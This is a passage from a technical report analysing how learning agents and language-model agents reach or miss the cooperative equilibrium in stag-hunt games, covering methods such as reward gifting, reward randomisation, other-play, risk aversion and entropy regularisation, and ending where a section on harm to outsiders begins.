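In the row for −2, which is the running example, a quarter of the pairs learned to hunt even without gifts. The learners' exploration may explain this. A Q-learner with random initial estimates prefers hunting about half the time, so both agents prefer it in about a quarter of pairs. At first, the agents chose at random in 30% of rounds, so an agent that preferred hunting hunted 85% of the time. That is above p* when p* is 0.75, slightly below it at 0.875, and clearly below it at 0.917.

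Gifting helped a lot under the heavier penalties, and chance is unlikely to explain those gains because there were so many runs. Chance could explain the decrease from 25.4% to 22.0% in the mildest game, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. Gifting helped less in larger groups. At a penalty of −6, it raised the success rate from 7.8% to 12.1% with three players and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

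Gifts don't make hunting less risky relative to taking the hare, although Wang and colleagues describe them as reducing the risk of hunting. An agent receives its partner's gift whichever it chooses, so p* doesn't change. But a gift can affect a Q-learner's estimate of the reward for hunting. If a lone hunter loses 6 and receives 10, hunting appears to yield 4, and the agent may keep hunting until it has tried the alternatives often enough to learn that they yield more. This would explain why larger penalties required larger gifts.

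Gifts also helped when Wang and colleagues calculated the learning path from exact average rewards, so that sampling errors could not mislead the agents. The gain there probably comes from which actions the gifts are attached to. Suppose each agent starts by hunting without a gift 45% of the time, taking the hare without a gift 5% of the time, and taking the hare with a gift the other 50%. Giving lowers the agent's own reward so much that it stops giving before its other behavior changes much, and it then hunts almost nine times in ten. If the gifts are attached to hunting instead, dropping them shifts the agent toward the hare. Gifting therefore makes the effective starting points more varied, which helps most when nearly all of them would otherwise lead to the hare. This would also explain why about 20% of pairs succeeded with gifts regardless of the penalty.

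In a one-shot game, a gift cannot signal an intention to hunt, because each agent chooses its gift and its action at the same time. In a ten-round version with a penalty of −6, where each agent saw the other's last action, gifting raised the success rate from 0% to 19.7%. A gift could work as a signal in this version, and agents might learn to hunt only with partners who give. The proof about unchanged equilibria no longer applies here.

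Both agents need the option to give reward, and something in the environment has to carry out the transfer. For agents from different companies, that might mean real payments. A selfish learner also has little reason to give away reward, so the method relies on agents doing it by accident before they learn not to.

### Training in the wrong game on purpose

Reward randomisation changes the rewards only in the first part of training. Tang and colleagues train pairs of agents in several versions of a game with randomly altered payoffs, test every pair in the original game, and keep the pair that earns the most. They then fine-tune that pair by training it further on the original rewards. The altered games serve only to find policies from which this further training leads to the better outcome.

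For the two-action stag hunt, they draw all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and give a proof that at least one of N altered games leads to joint hunting with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. The correct probability is slightly lower, 1 − 0.625^N, because each draw succeeds with probability 3/8. In a quarter of draws, hunting is better whatever the partner does, and both agents learn to hunt. Another quarter are coordination games, and by symmetry half of those end with joint hunting. In the remaining half of draws, an agent whose partner hunts does better by not hunting, so learning cannot end at joint hunting. The proof uses a success rate of 0.4 per draw because it also counts games in which both agents at first move towards hunting but one later turns back.

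The correction makes little practical difference, since ten draws succeed 99.1% of the time instead of 99.4%. The formula doesn't include the original penalty, because the agents never experience it while learning to hunt. In the harshest of Tang and colleagues' matrix games, restarting gradient ascent on the original payoffs would take thousands of attempts on average, but randomising the payoffs takes fewer than three.

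Larger games have too many possible reward functions to sample blindly, so Tang and colleagues keep the events that the original game rewards and change only how much each is worth. In Monster-Hunt, these events are catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. In some altered games, the agents learned to stand together in a corner and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning, the selected pairs always learned a better strategy, which was to meet first and then walk to the monster side by side. The method also worked with three agents.

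One method that fell short in Monster-Hunt was training both agents on their combined reward, which is equivalent to making both fully prosocial. If each meeting with the monster counts as a single decision, sharing rewards lowers the critical belief from 0.57 to 0.29. That is still above the one-in-four chance that an untrained partner next to the monster steps onto it, so even fully prosocial agents would slightly prefer the apple. The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the Markov Stag Hunt, where prosociality had its weakest effect.

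In *Agar.io*, Tang and colleagues varied the reward for eating the other agent and the degree to which the agents shared rewards. Under the standard rules the improvement was small, with an average reward of 4.3 compared with 3.8 for the best of several ordinary runs. When agents lost no reward for losing mass, the difference was much larger:

| Training | Average reward | Joint hunts per episode |
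|---|---|---|
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Shared rewards, no reward for eating the partner | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Separate rewards, no reward for eating the partner | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on the original rewards | 8.9 | 2.0 |

Removing the incentive to eat the partner raised the average reward more than sharing rewards did, although sharing produced more joint hunts. The fine-tuned agents also took turns letting each other eat part of their mass. The eater gains reward and the eaten agent loses none, so both benefit from taking turns. This is the best outcome under the game's scoring, though the designer probably didn't intend it. Each result comes from only three seeds.

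Because fine-tuning restores the original rewards, the finished agents are as selfish as before, and they keep hunting together only because neither gains by leaving. In a prisoner's dilemma, fine-tuning would teach them to defect again. Restoring the original rewards protects an agent from the exploitation that a permanently prosocial one risks, but the method can't sustain cooperation that isn't already an equilibrium. The developer must also control both agents during training, be able to vary the rewards, and run training many times instead of once.

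## What happens when separately trained agents meet?

Reward randomisation and the other methods described so far raise the chance that a training run ends with both agents hunting the stag. But when an agent from such a run is paired with a partner from a different run, it can still earn less than an agent that never learned to cooperate.

### From one run to many

In Garrido-Merchán's two-symbol game, agents trained together score 1 if they settle on the same symbol, whichever it is. If half of all runs settle on each symbol, agents from different runs score only 0.5 on average when paired. More training within each run can't improve this, because every run already has the highest score. Garrido-Merchán traces the problem to treating a shared-payoff game as one decision about joint actions. That simplification preserves the best achievable score but leaves out which of several optimal joint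 actions each agent will pick.

The stag hunt has two equilibria, and every designer can see from the payoffs that hunting together is the better one for everyone. All of them could therefore aim for it without consulting each other. But designers can only influence the outcome through their choice of training method, which may lead to either equilibrium.

Let q be the share of trained agents that hunt the stag, and suppose that each agent meets a random stranger once. With the payoffs from the running example, a hunter earns 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 on average, while an agent that takes the hare earns 1. Hunting therefore earns more only if q is above 0.75. This threshold is the critical belief p*, with the share of hunters replacing the probability that one partner hunts.

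| Share of agents that hunt, q | Average payoff with own training partner | Average payoff with a stranger | Hunter's average with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none hunt |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the two averages is 4q(1 − q), which is largest when half of the agents hunt. It is zero when all of them take the hare, so a cross-play test can show no gap because every run failed in the same way. A developer needs to check both that agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners and that they reach the higher payoff.

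A method that makes hunting more common can also make strangers worse off. In one experiment, the opponent-shaping method Meta-MAPG raised the share of starting points that led to the stag from 27% to 43%. With the running payoffs, the same change would raise the average payoff within runs from 1.27 to 1.43 but lower the average between strangers from 0.48 to 0.45. More than three quarters of the agents must hunt before strangers do better, on average, than they would if everyone took the hare.

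Further learning doesn't necessarily repair a mismatch. Suppose a hunter and a hare-taker keep learning at the same rate after they meet. The hunter gains 3 by switching to the hare, while its partner gains only 1 by joining the hunt. If both learn by gradient ascent on their action probabilities, the hunter switches to the hare before its partner joins the hunt, so both end up taking the hare.

### Choosing without shared labels

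*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training agents separately so that they do well together at their first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but separate runs can settle on different ones. If two separately trained agents each pick among the nine at random, they average 1/9, or about 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9.

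Their method, *other-play*, finds the odd lever by training an agent with partners that may label the same things differently. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel actions and observations without changing the game. In each episode, training randomly relabels the game for each agent independently. An agent can't rely on "the third lever" meaning the same thing to its partner, so it learns to use only features that relabelling doesn't change. In 30 runs, other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with partners they hadn't trained with. Self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with new partners.

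Hu and colleagues also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have a limited number of hints. Its five colours are interchangeable, so the method used them as the symmetry. The table compares versions of one learning algorithm, each trained 12 times with different seeds and network designs. Two versions had an extra task, predicting whether a card was playable. A perfect score is 25.

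| Training | With own partner | With an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The training methods scored almost identically when agents played with partners from the same run, but their scores differed by nearly 20 points when partners came from different runs. The prediction task alone improved play between agents from different runs slightly more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what the cards show, which makes private codes less likely. Coordination also depended on network design, since the simplest networks trained with other-play coordinated almost perfectly, while larger ones developed different strategies.

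Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same training method, so playing well with similarly trained agents did not make it a good partner for people.

Other-play needs a way to choose between solutions that score equally well. Suppose there are three levers, two paying 1 and one paying 0.5. If both agents pick at random between the first two, they match half the time and average 0.5, the same as if both pick the third. Two other-play agents may break this tie differently and score 0. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that other-play is therefore not optimal when designers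 share an algorithm but have no common labels. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the extended method is optimal. But they argue that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so a formal problem whose solution depends on it does not capture the original aim.

In the two-action stag hunt, other-play reduces to ordinary self-play, because swapping the names of the stag and the hare would change the payoffs and so isn't a symmetry. Hu and colleagues assume that both agents receive the same reward. Designers could meet that assumption by training both agents on the average of the two players' payoffs, but this would make the agents prosocial, which is already enough in the running example for pairs that start at even odds to end up hunting the stag.

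Relabelling does matter if there are several equally good stags. Suppose there are two kinds, and hunters earn 2 each if they choose the same kind and −2 each if they don't. Agents trained by self-play could settle on either kind and earn 2. Under other-play, the partner is equally likely to hunt either kind, so hunting a stag earns 0 on average and hunting the hare, which earns 1, is better. The agents give up the better equilibrium because they have no way to agree on which stag to hunt.

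### A few observations of the existing group

A developer whose agent will join an established group may be able to watch that group first. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, record a small number of situations and what the group's members did in them. They then train all the agents in a simulation, rewarding each for its results in the game and for matching the recorded actions. The sample is too small to copy a complete policy from, but it can guide training toward the group's equilibrium.

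The effect on a basin of attraction is easy to calculate for the running example. Let each agent maximise its expected payoff plus λ times the logarithm of its probability of hunting, which is the imitation term when every recorded action is a hunt. For the logistic parameter θ, the slope becomes

(1 − x)[xD(y) + λ].

Two agents that each hunt half the time have D = −1, so both start to hunt more if λ is above 0.5. The advantage of hunting then grows, and they keep shifting towards it until they always hunt the stag together. The developer can then remove the imitation term, because joint hunting is an equilibrium of the original game. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for agents that start from a policy corrected to fit the observations, then take turns switching to the best reply to each other. If following a convention becomes more attractive as the partner follows it more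 closely, observations never shrink the set of starting policies that lead to that convention, and some observations enlarge it.

They tested the method on three tasks, including two in which no equilibrium is meaningfully better than another. In a traffic game with ten agents, 20 training runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A newcomer could learn which side the others drove on from 20 observations, two for each agent, but that was too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. In a communication game, a speaker had to name one of three landmarks with one of 20 symbols, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. Agents paired from separate runs did badly, but a newcomer given a modest sample of the existing language reached high payoffs.

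Their third task was a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid, in which plants gave 1 point and a stag gave both agents 5 if they stepped on it together. Ordinary independent training didn't produce joint hunting in any run. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, it often did, and the new agent earned almost as much with its hunting partner as two agents trained together to hunt.

As in the grid world of Yasir and colleagues, the agents in this game seem to have needed help discovering how to hunt, which observations of a working hunt provide. Distrust probably wasn't the main obstacle. A hunter that reached the stag alone gained and lost nothing, so p* is only 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 if each meeting with the stag counts as one decision.

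But a newcomer can observe stag hunting only if others already hunt. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train their hunters with altered rewards, removing the points for plants and adding 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. If the group takes the hare, the newcomer learns to take it too. That is the right choice for an agent that cannot change the group, but the group still doesn't hunt the stag.

### Training with varied partners

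When a developer has no sample of the real partners, it can train with many artificial ones, but choosing them is difficult. If an agent has one policy for everyone and trains with a population produced by ordinary runs of a hard stag hunt, most of its partners take the hare, so it learns to do the same. A developer could fill the population with hunters instead, but the agent would then be prepared for partners it may never meet. Lerer and Peysakhovich similarly argue that training against a mixture of partners makes an agent more robust but cannot make incompatible conventions compatible. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores.

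Varied partners are more useful if the agent can recognise which kind it has met. Suppose a hunt lasts ten rounds, partners never change their policy, and the agent sees what its partner did in the previous round. If the agent hunts first and then copies its partner, it earns 20 with a hunter and 7 with a hare-taker. If it takes the hare every round, it earns 10 with either. Hunting first therefore earns more on average if more than 3/13 of partners (about 23%) hunt. In a single round, more than 75% would have to hunt.

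An even more cautious agent takes the hare first and then copies its partner's last move. It earns 19 with a partner that always hunts and 10 with one that always takes the hare, so with either partner it does at least as well as it would by taking the hare throughout. It also does better than the agent that hunts first when fewer than 75% of partners are hunters. But agents that adapt well to these fixed partners can still fail with each other. When two cautious agents meet, each waits for the other to hunt, and they take the hare in all ten rounds. When a cautious agent meets one that hunts first, each keeps copying the other's last move, so exactly one of them hunts in every round and both finish with −5.

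Researchers call the general problem *ad hoc teamwork*, meaning cooperation with unfamiliar teammates that the developer doesn't control. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what information the critic should receive while several controlled agents learn to work with such teammates. One version of the critic received only the controlled agents' histories of observations and actions, while the other also received their teammates' histories.

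Extra information can help, though not always, when the outcome depends heavily on who the teammates are. In one example, two controlled agents join four others, and the team scores 1 if all six choose the same digit. The four others mostly choose 0 in half the episodes and mostly choose 1 in the rest. A critic that can tell these teams apart can separate the effect of an agent's action from the effect of which teammates it has. If the controlled agents already choose 0 in 80% of rounds, telling the teams apart reduces the variance of the training signal for that choice from 0.221 to 0.124. If they choose 0 in only 20%, it raises the variance to 0.281.

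McAlinden and colleagues also used a grid-world stag hunt in which at least two adjacent agents must try to catch a stag at the same moment, and a failed attempt lowers the whole team's reward. With one of the two algorithms they tested, the better-informed critic raised average returns with all four types of teammate, and the increase was statistically significant for three. The higher returns could mean that the agents caught more stags or only that they made fewer failed attempts. The team also shared one reward, which removes the temptation to leave a partner hunting alone. The test teammates came from the same range of types as those in training.

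### Partners that make mistakes

A partner can also be unreliable even if it has learned the same equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues, whose more risk-averse agents settled on the hare in self-play, tested this by replacing a share δ of the partner's actions with a fixed action, such as moving in one set direction. They varied δ and measured how much of its original return each pair kept. Pairs that had learned to hunt the stag lost a much larger share of their return than pairs that had learned to take the hare.

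This measure favours hare-taking because it scores each pair relative to its own starting return. The hunters started with about three times the hare-takers' return, so they could lose 60% of it and still earn more than hare-takers that lost nothing. In that game's payoff table, a hare-taker always earns 2, and a hunter earns 4(1 − δ) when its partner fails to hunt with probability δ. At every positive δ, the hunter keeps a smaller share of its original payoff than the hare-taker does, but it earns more until δ reaches 0.5. With the running payoffs, the hunter earns more only until δ reaches 0.25, which is 1 − p*.

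In a stag hunt, waiting can help when a partner occasionally moves the wrong way by mistake, but not when a competent, separately trained partner always goes for the hare.

Gonzales and colleagues paired agents from different algorithms in the cooking game *Overcooked*. In nearly all pairings, the risk-averse agent earned at least as much reward as its partner, and at moderate levels of risk aversion it earned two to three times as much. Both cooks receive the same reward for delivering a soup, so the difference must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as picking up a plate. The difference suggests that the risk-averse agent kept working when its partner was unhelpful, but it doesn't show how many more soups the pair delivered.

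### Does robustness cost the better equilibrium?

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, argue that it need not. During training they replace each agent's partner with an adversary that tries to lower the agent's payoff but is penalised for departing from the real partner's policy. Weakening the penalty raises the agent's risk aversion, τ, and prepares it for partners that behave much worse than the real one.

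They prove two results for games in which players share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. The first is that in one class of these games, greater risk aversion always increases the expected shared reward, because agents work harder when they count less on others. For example, suppose two robots push an object to a target a distance *a* away. Risk-neutral robots each contribute a/3, but the pair would do best if each contributed 0.4a. A moderate level of risk aversion makes each contribute exactly 0.4a, and a higher level makes them work too hard. The second result is that in symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, equilibria in which one player does much less than the other disappear as τ rises.

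The experiments mostly fit this account. In a simplified *Overcooked* kitchen where moving uses energy, ordinary PPO always produced one agent that worked and one that free-rode. Pairing agents from different runs could then put two free-riders together. Risk-averse agents shared the work, earned more reward in training and did almost as well with unfamiliar partners. In a game where two chasers pursue a runner, risk-averse agents earned slightly less in training but did much better with unfamiliar partners. Training with more random behaviour, which other researchers had found helpful in Hanabi, did not remove free-riding.

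Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to debate school mathematics problems. In every pairing of separately trained models of different sizes, the share of problems that both answered correctly was 3% to 19% higher than with ordinary training. All the models came from the Qwen family, so they had more in common than their separate debate training suggests.

None of these tasks is a stag hunt, and the difference matters. In the effort games, the danger is that a partner will do nothing, and an agent protects itself by doing the work. In a stag hunt the danger is the same, but an agent protects itself by abandoning the hunt. Risk aversion therefore pushes the agent away from the better equilibrium. For the entropic agents introduced earlier, with b measuring risk aversion, the critical belief in the running example becomes

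(e^(2b) − e^(−b)) / (e^(2b) − e^(−2b)).

It rises from 0.75 for a risk-neutral agent to 0.90 at b = 0.5 and 0.97 at b = 1.

If only half of the strangers hunt, a cautious agent loses nothing by taking the hare, because that is the better choice anyway. If 80% of them hunt, a risk-neutral agent should hunt too, for an average payoff of 1.2, while an agent with b = 0.5 takes the hare for 1 and so loses an average of 0.2 per meeting. But if most developers train their agents to be equally cautious, the share of hunters falls below 75%. Taking the hare then becomes the better choice for the other agents too, and every agent ends up with 1 instead of 2.

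## Do language-model agents choose the better outcome without talking?

The learners in the earlier sections started with random weights or with a policy already trained in the game. A language model starts with tendencies acquired in pretraining on a huge amount of text and in later training to follow instructions. Its prompt also gives the rules and payoffs, so it doesn't have to discover by chance that a joint hunt is possible. Its probability of hunting in the first round depends on the model and the prompt, and may be far from one half.

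The language models in these stag hunts also adapt differently, because their weights never change. The program adds the results of earlier rounds to the prompt, and the model may change its choice after reading them. The next game starts without this history, so the model begins it with the same tendencies as before.

A few sentences in the prompt can therefore change agents' behavior as much as a long training run, for better or worse. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play short prisoner's dilemmas and then public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. After each stage, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a short strategic lesson for the next stage's prompt. The lessons taught the agents to expect betrayal, even though cooperation could have earned them more in the final game. Agents with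 these lessons earned an average of 153.6 tokens in that game, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games and 251.1 for agents that had played the same sequence but received generic advice instead of the lessons.

### How group size raises the required confidence

Most experiments with language models use stag hunts that succeed only if every player joins. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players get 10 each if they all hunt the stag. A player who takes the hare always gets 3 and leaves anyone hunting the stag with 0. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) uses ten players, with payoffs of 20 for a successful hunt, 12 for the hare and 0 for a failed hunt.

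In the ten-player game, let J be the probability that all nine partners hunt. Hunting yields 20J on average and the hare yields 12, so hunting is better only if J is above 0.6, which is the critical belief applied to the partners as a group. If the partners choose independently and each hunts with probability y, then J = y⁹, and hunting is better only if y is above 0.6^(1/9), or about 0.945. If each partner tosses a coin, all nine hunt in an average of one round in 512, so hunting yields only about 0.04 on average.

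The table shows how confident an agent must be in each independent partner when the hunt needs everyone.

| Players | Hare pays 30% of the stag (Madmoun and Lahlou) | Hare pays 60% of the stag (Ilami and Heydari) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

Coordinating on a hunt is much easier when it can succeed without everyone. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, and in its main setting three hunters out of five are enough. Hunting is then worthwhile for an agent that puts the chance of each partner hunting at about 0.39 or higher, compared with 0.84 if all five had to hunt.

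### Four model families

In their main test, Madmoun and Lahlou grouped four models from different developers: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They also tested groups of two pairs, each pair from a single model family. In half of the conditions, every agent first broadcast a non-binding one-word message.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
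|---|---|---|
| Four different families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same families | 52.2% | 100% |

The paper reports 30 trials per condition for its other experiments but gives no number for the stag hunt, so it is hard to say how precise these rates are. The game's length is also unclear. The prompt gives ten rounds but the rules give three, and the top average payoff of 30 fits three rounds.

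Without messages, the groups of two pairs earned an average of 17.9 per agent, with a spread of 11.8. Over three rounds, hunting together earns 30 and taking the hare earns 9. If 42% of groups had hunted together in every round and the rest had taken the hare in every round, the average would be 17.9 and the standard deviation 10.4. So the groups probably tended to settle on one outcome for the whole game, as pairs of reinforcement learners do.

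### Ten copies of one model

Ilami and Heydari's agents were all copies of qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The agents played 20 rounds and could not send messages. In the most restricted condition, each agent saw its own past results, whether the last hunt had succeeded, and how many agents had taken the hare, but not what any particular agent had done. Ilami and Heydari ran each condition 12 times.

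They report near-optimal coordination even in the restricted condition. Their measure adds up all ten agents' payoffs and counts each round 5% less than the one before. The total would be 2,566 if all ten hunted in every round and 1,540 if they all took the hare in every round. The agents averaged 2,082, only about halfway between the two, so all ten hunted in roughly 53% to 80% of rounds (with early rounds counting more), depending on how many agents took the hare when a hunt failed.

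When every agent could see every other agent's past actions, the average rose to 2,408, but the trend across seven levels of visibility was not statistically significant. A randomly chosen group from the restricted condition was slightly more likely to earn more than one with full visibility than to earn less. Most restricted groups may therefore have done well, with a few very bad runs pulling down their average. A run can go very badly because nine hunters earn nothing when the tenth takes the hare. In a further test that revealed some agents' past actions mainly towards the end of the game, the average was 1,247, less than the agents would have earned by always taking the hare.

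The agents also imitated one another. When the share of stag hunters an agent could observe was 10 percentage points higher, its own probability of hunting stag shifted about 6.6 points further upward in the next round. Imitation was stronger in the stag hunt than in the other five games that Ilami and Heydari tested. Such imitation strengthens whichever choice is already common, much as learning does within a basin of attraction.

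### Why the harder game went better

Four agents from different model families failed completely in a game that required a confidence of 0.67 in each partner, while ten copies of a much smaller model often succeeded in a game that required 0.945. The required confidence therefore can't explain the difference in results. The copies shared the same habits, which might explain it, but the two experiments also differed in wording.

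Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt describes the joint hunt as the best collective outcome and the hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome". It tells each agent that its sole objective is its own score, and asks it to reason step by step about the risk of coordination failure before choosing. Ilami and Heydari's prompt ends its description of the payoffs by saying that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on the stag. It asks for the choice first, then a reason of at most 12 words. The wording of each prompt favours the result its agents produced, and neither experiment swapped the wording while keeping the models and payoffs fixed.

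*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) later showed how large such effects can be, although its agents could send messages. It used the same four-player game and the same four models, with 20 trials of five rounds per condition, and limited which messages each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages, and in a star, the outer agents saw only the central agent's. Some prompts disclosed these limits, while others omitted both the limits and the number of players.

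| Messages each agent could see | All four hunted, limits disclosed | All four hunted, limits not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The central agent's, or everyone's for the central agent (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they reasoned about information hidden from them. That fits the results for the ring and the star, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter prompt also raised cooperation from 70% to 100% when every message was visible. The shorter prompt also left out the number of players, which may have mattered too. Whatever the cause, it took the agents in the ring from almost never hunting together to always doing so, even though they received the same messages under both prompts.

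The game's name may also influence what the models choose. All of these experiments call the two actions stag and hare, and pretraining data contain many discussions of the stag hunt. A model may repeat from them that hunting together is best, or that hare is the prudent choice, without working through the payoffs in front of it. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that, in general, a model may reproduce what it has read instead of reasoning, and they cite earlier work in which a new story around the same payoffs changed a model's strategy. None of these experiments includes a version with neutral labels and unfamiliar payoffs, which would separate recall from reasoning.

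### Which models the results cover

The conditions without messages cover five models, all released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would play. Madmoun and Lahlou write that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern of 0% cooperation without messages and perfect cooperation with them. But they ran that check in a public goods game, not a stag hunt. Each token an agent contributed brought exactly one token back to it, so the agent lost nothing by contributing, whatever the others did. The game therefore lacks the risk that makes a stag hunt difficult.

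El Mir and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in some groups. When the prompt didn't mention the message limits, agents in a ring still hunted together in at least 96% of rounds. In games with one deceptive player, GPT-4o sometimes took the hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. After a betrayal in those games, it nearly always gave up hunting for good in groups of four, but did so less than half the time in groups of five or six. A model's behavior in one version of the game therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

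Liu and colleagues tested the newest range of models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, with each model playing copies of itself. When five agents played, at least three had to hunt to succeed, and the program reversed one agent's choices. The groups still succeeded in 97% of rounds. But the agents moved in turn and each could read what the earlier ones had reported, which removed most of the uncertainty. The payoffs also favored hunting. Against partners who hunt half the time, hunting yields an average of 2.75, compared with 2 for choosing the hare, so even an agent with no idea what its partners would do should hunt.

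### Shared pretraining

Language models from different companies are trained separately but on much of the same text, so they are not fully independent. For example, in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, nobody told the four model families which word to send, yet 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds were "stag". The two-symbol learners described earlier could have agreed on a signal that easily only with partners from their own training runs.

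Shared habits lower the confidence an agent needs in each partner. Suppose that in Ilami and Heydari's game, all nine partners make the same choice with probability w, because they share a habit, and choose independently otherwise. If each hunts with probability y, all nine hunt with probability wy + (1 − w)y⁹. For this to reach the required 0.6, y must be 0.945 when w = 0, about 0.88 when w = 0.5, and 0.6 when w = 1. Ten copies of one model are closer to w = 1 than four models from four companies are, though random sampling still makes the copies differ.

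But shared habits help only if they favour hunting the stag. The four families never hunted together without messages, though they agreed on a signal once they could send one, so their common background helped them communicate but did not make the joint hunt their default. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models of the same family coordinate better because they share implicit behavioural patterns. Their 52.2% fits that idea, but it could also reflect how often each family hunts. In El Mir and colleagues' ring with disclosed limits, Llama hunted 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, compared with 8% for DeepSeek and 7% for Mixtral. When a hunt needs everyone, one family that rarely hunts is enough to make it fail. Groups with two families instead of four are less likely to include such a family, so they would succeed more often even if agents coordinated no better with their own family than with others.

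Testing a mixed group of models is in effect cross-play, and a developer who tests only copies of one model can easily miss this failure.

### Choosing a convention with entropy

Some developers train a group of language models to work together instead of relying on the models' existing habits. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that such groups are unreliable because nothing in their design determines which of several workable conventions the agents will follow. One agent may divide up a task while another expects a debate. To address this, they add a bonus to each agent's reward equal to a temperature α times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The result is the quantal response equilibrium from the discussion of exploration, except that α can vary between agents and situations.

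Xie and colleagues prove that only one such equilibrium exists if the lowest α is larger than a constant L_c, which measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives. Learning converges to that equilibrium at a steady rate if the policies stay somewhat random and further smoothness assumptions hold. They could check the main condition directly only in a text version of the card game Hanabi. Estimating L_c for the larger tasks would have taken too much computation, so they tracked how far the policies moved during training, which can indicate instability but can't confirm that the equilibrium is unique.

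The method has two versions. The first learns settings such as the sampling temperature without changing the models' weights, and the second fine-tunes the models by reinforcement learning. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first improved results by an average of 4.3 percentage points over comparable methods, and the second by 8.5. In both versions, a coordinator sends all the agents a strategy message of up to 70 tokens and then combines their answers, so the gains don't show what the method would do for agents that cannot communicate. The benchmarks also don't include a stag hunt.

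Making the equilibrium unique also doesn't guarantee that it is the better one. Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two agents get 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and 0 if they differ. Above a temperature of about 0.26, only the equilibrium near L remains, but L is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. In this report's stag hunt example, where hare is risk-dominant, a high enough temperature removes the stag equilibrium, as calculated earlier.

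The agents' shared interests don't prevent this. Xie and colleagues say that L_c is zero in a fully cooperative game, which would mean that any positive temperature guarantees a unique equilibrium. But their example gives both agents the same payoff and still has three equilibria at temperatures below 0.26, so by their theorem its L_c can't be zero. A developer who wants the agents to hunt the stag would have to add something that favours it, such as observations of successful hunts or a concern for the partner's payoff.

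### What changing the weights would do

None of the stag hunt experiments above trains the models on the rewards they earn, so the experiments show how the models behave before such training but not how they would behave after it. The theory for reinforcement learners suggests that this initial behavior would matter a great deal. Four models that never hunt together would never receive the reward for a joint hunt, so they could not learn from it. Models that usually hunt could learn either to keep hunting or to stop.

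Suppose ten agents in Ilami and Heydari's game learn by policy gradient from one-round games. If each starts by hunting 95% of the time, the average payoff is 12.6 for hunting and 12 for the hare, so training makes hunting more likely. If each starts at 94%, the average payoff for hunting falls to 11.5, and training gradually eliminates it. A prompt change that lowered each agent's starting probability of hunting from 95% to 94% would therefore lead the group to the worse outcome.

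## Is the outcome that pays the learners best also the safe one?

The methods described so far help agents reach the equilibrium that gives them the highest rewards. But payoff dominance compares only the agents' own rewards. If two agents both gain by harming a customer or a bystander, the harm doesn't affect which equilibrium is payoff-dominant unless the developer includes it in the rewards.

### Putting the harm into the payoffs

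Suppose a joint hunt in the running example also harms an outsider by X. The two agents gain 1 each by moving from the hare to the stag, so the joint hunt does more harm than good whenever X is above 2. But the critical belief stays at 0.75 however large X is, because X appears in neither agent's reward.

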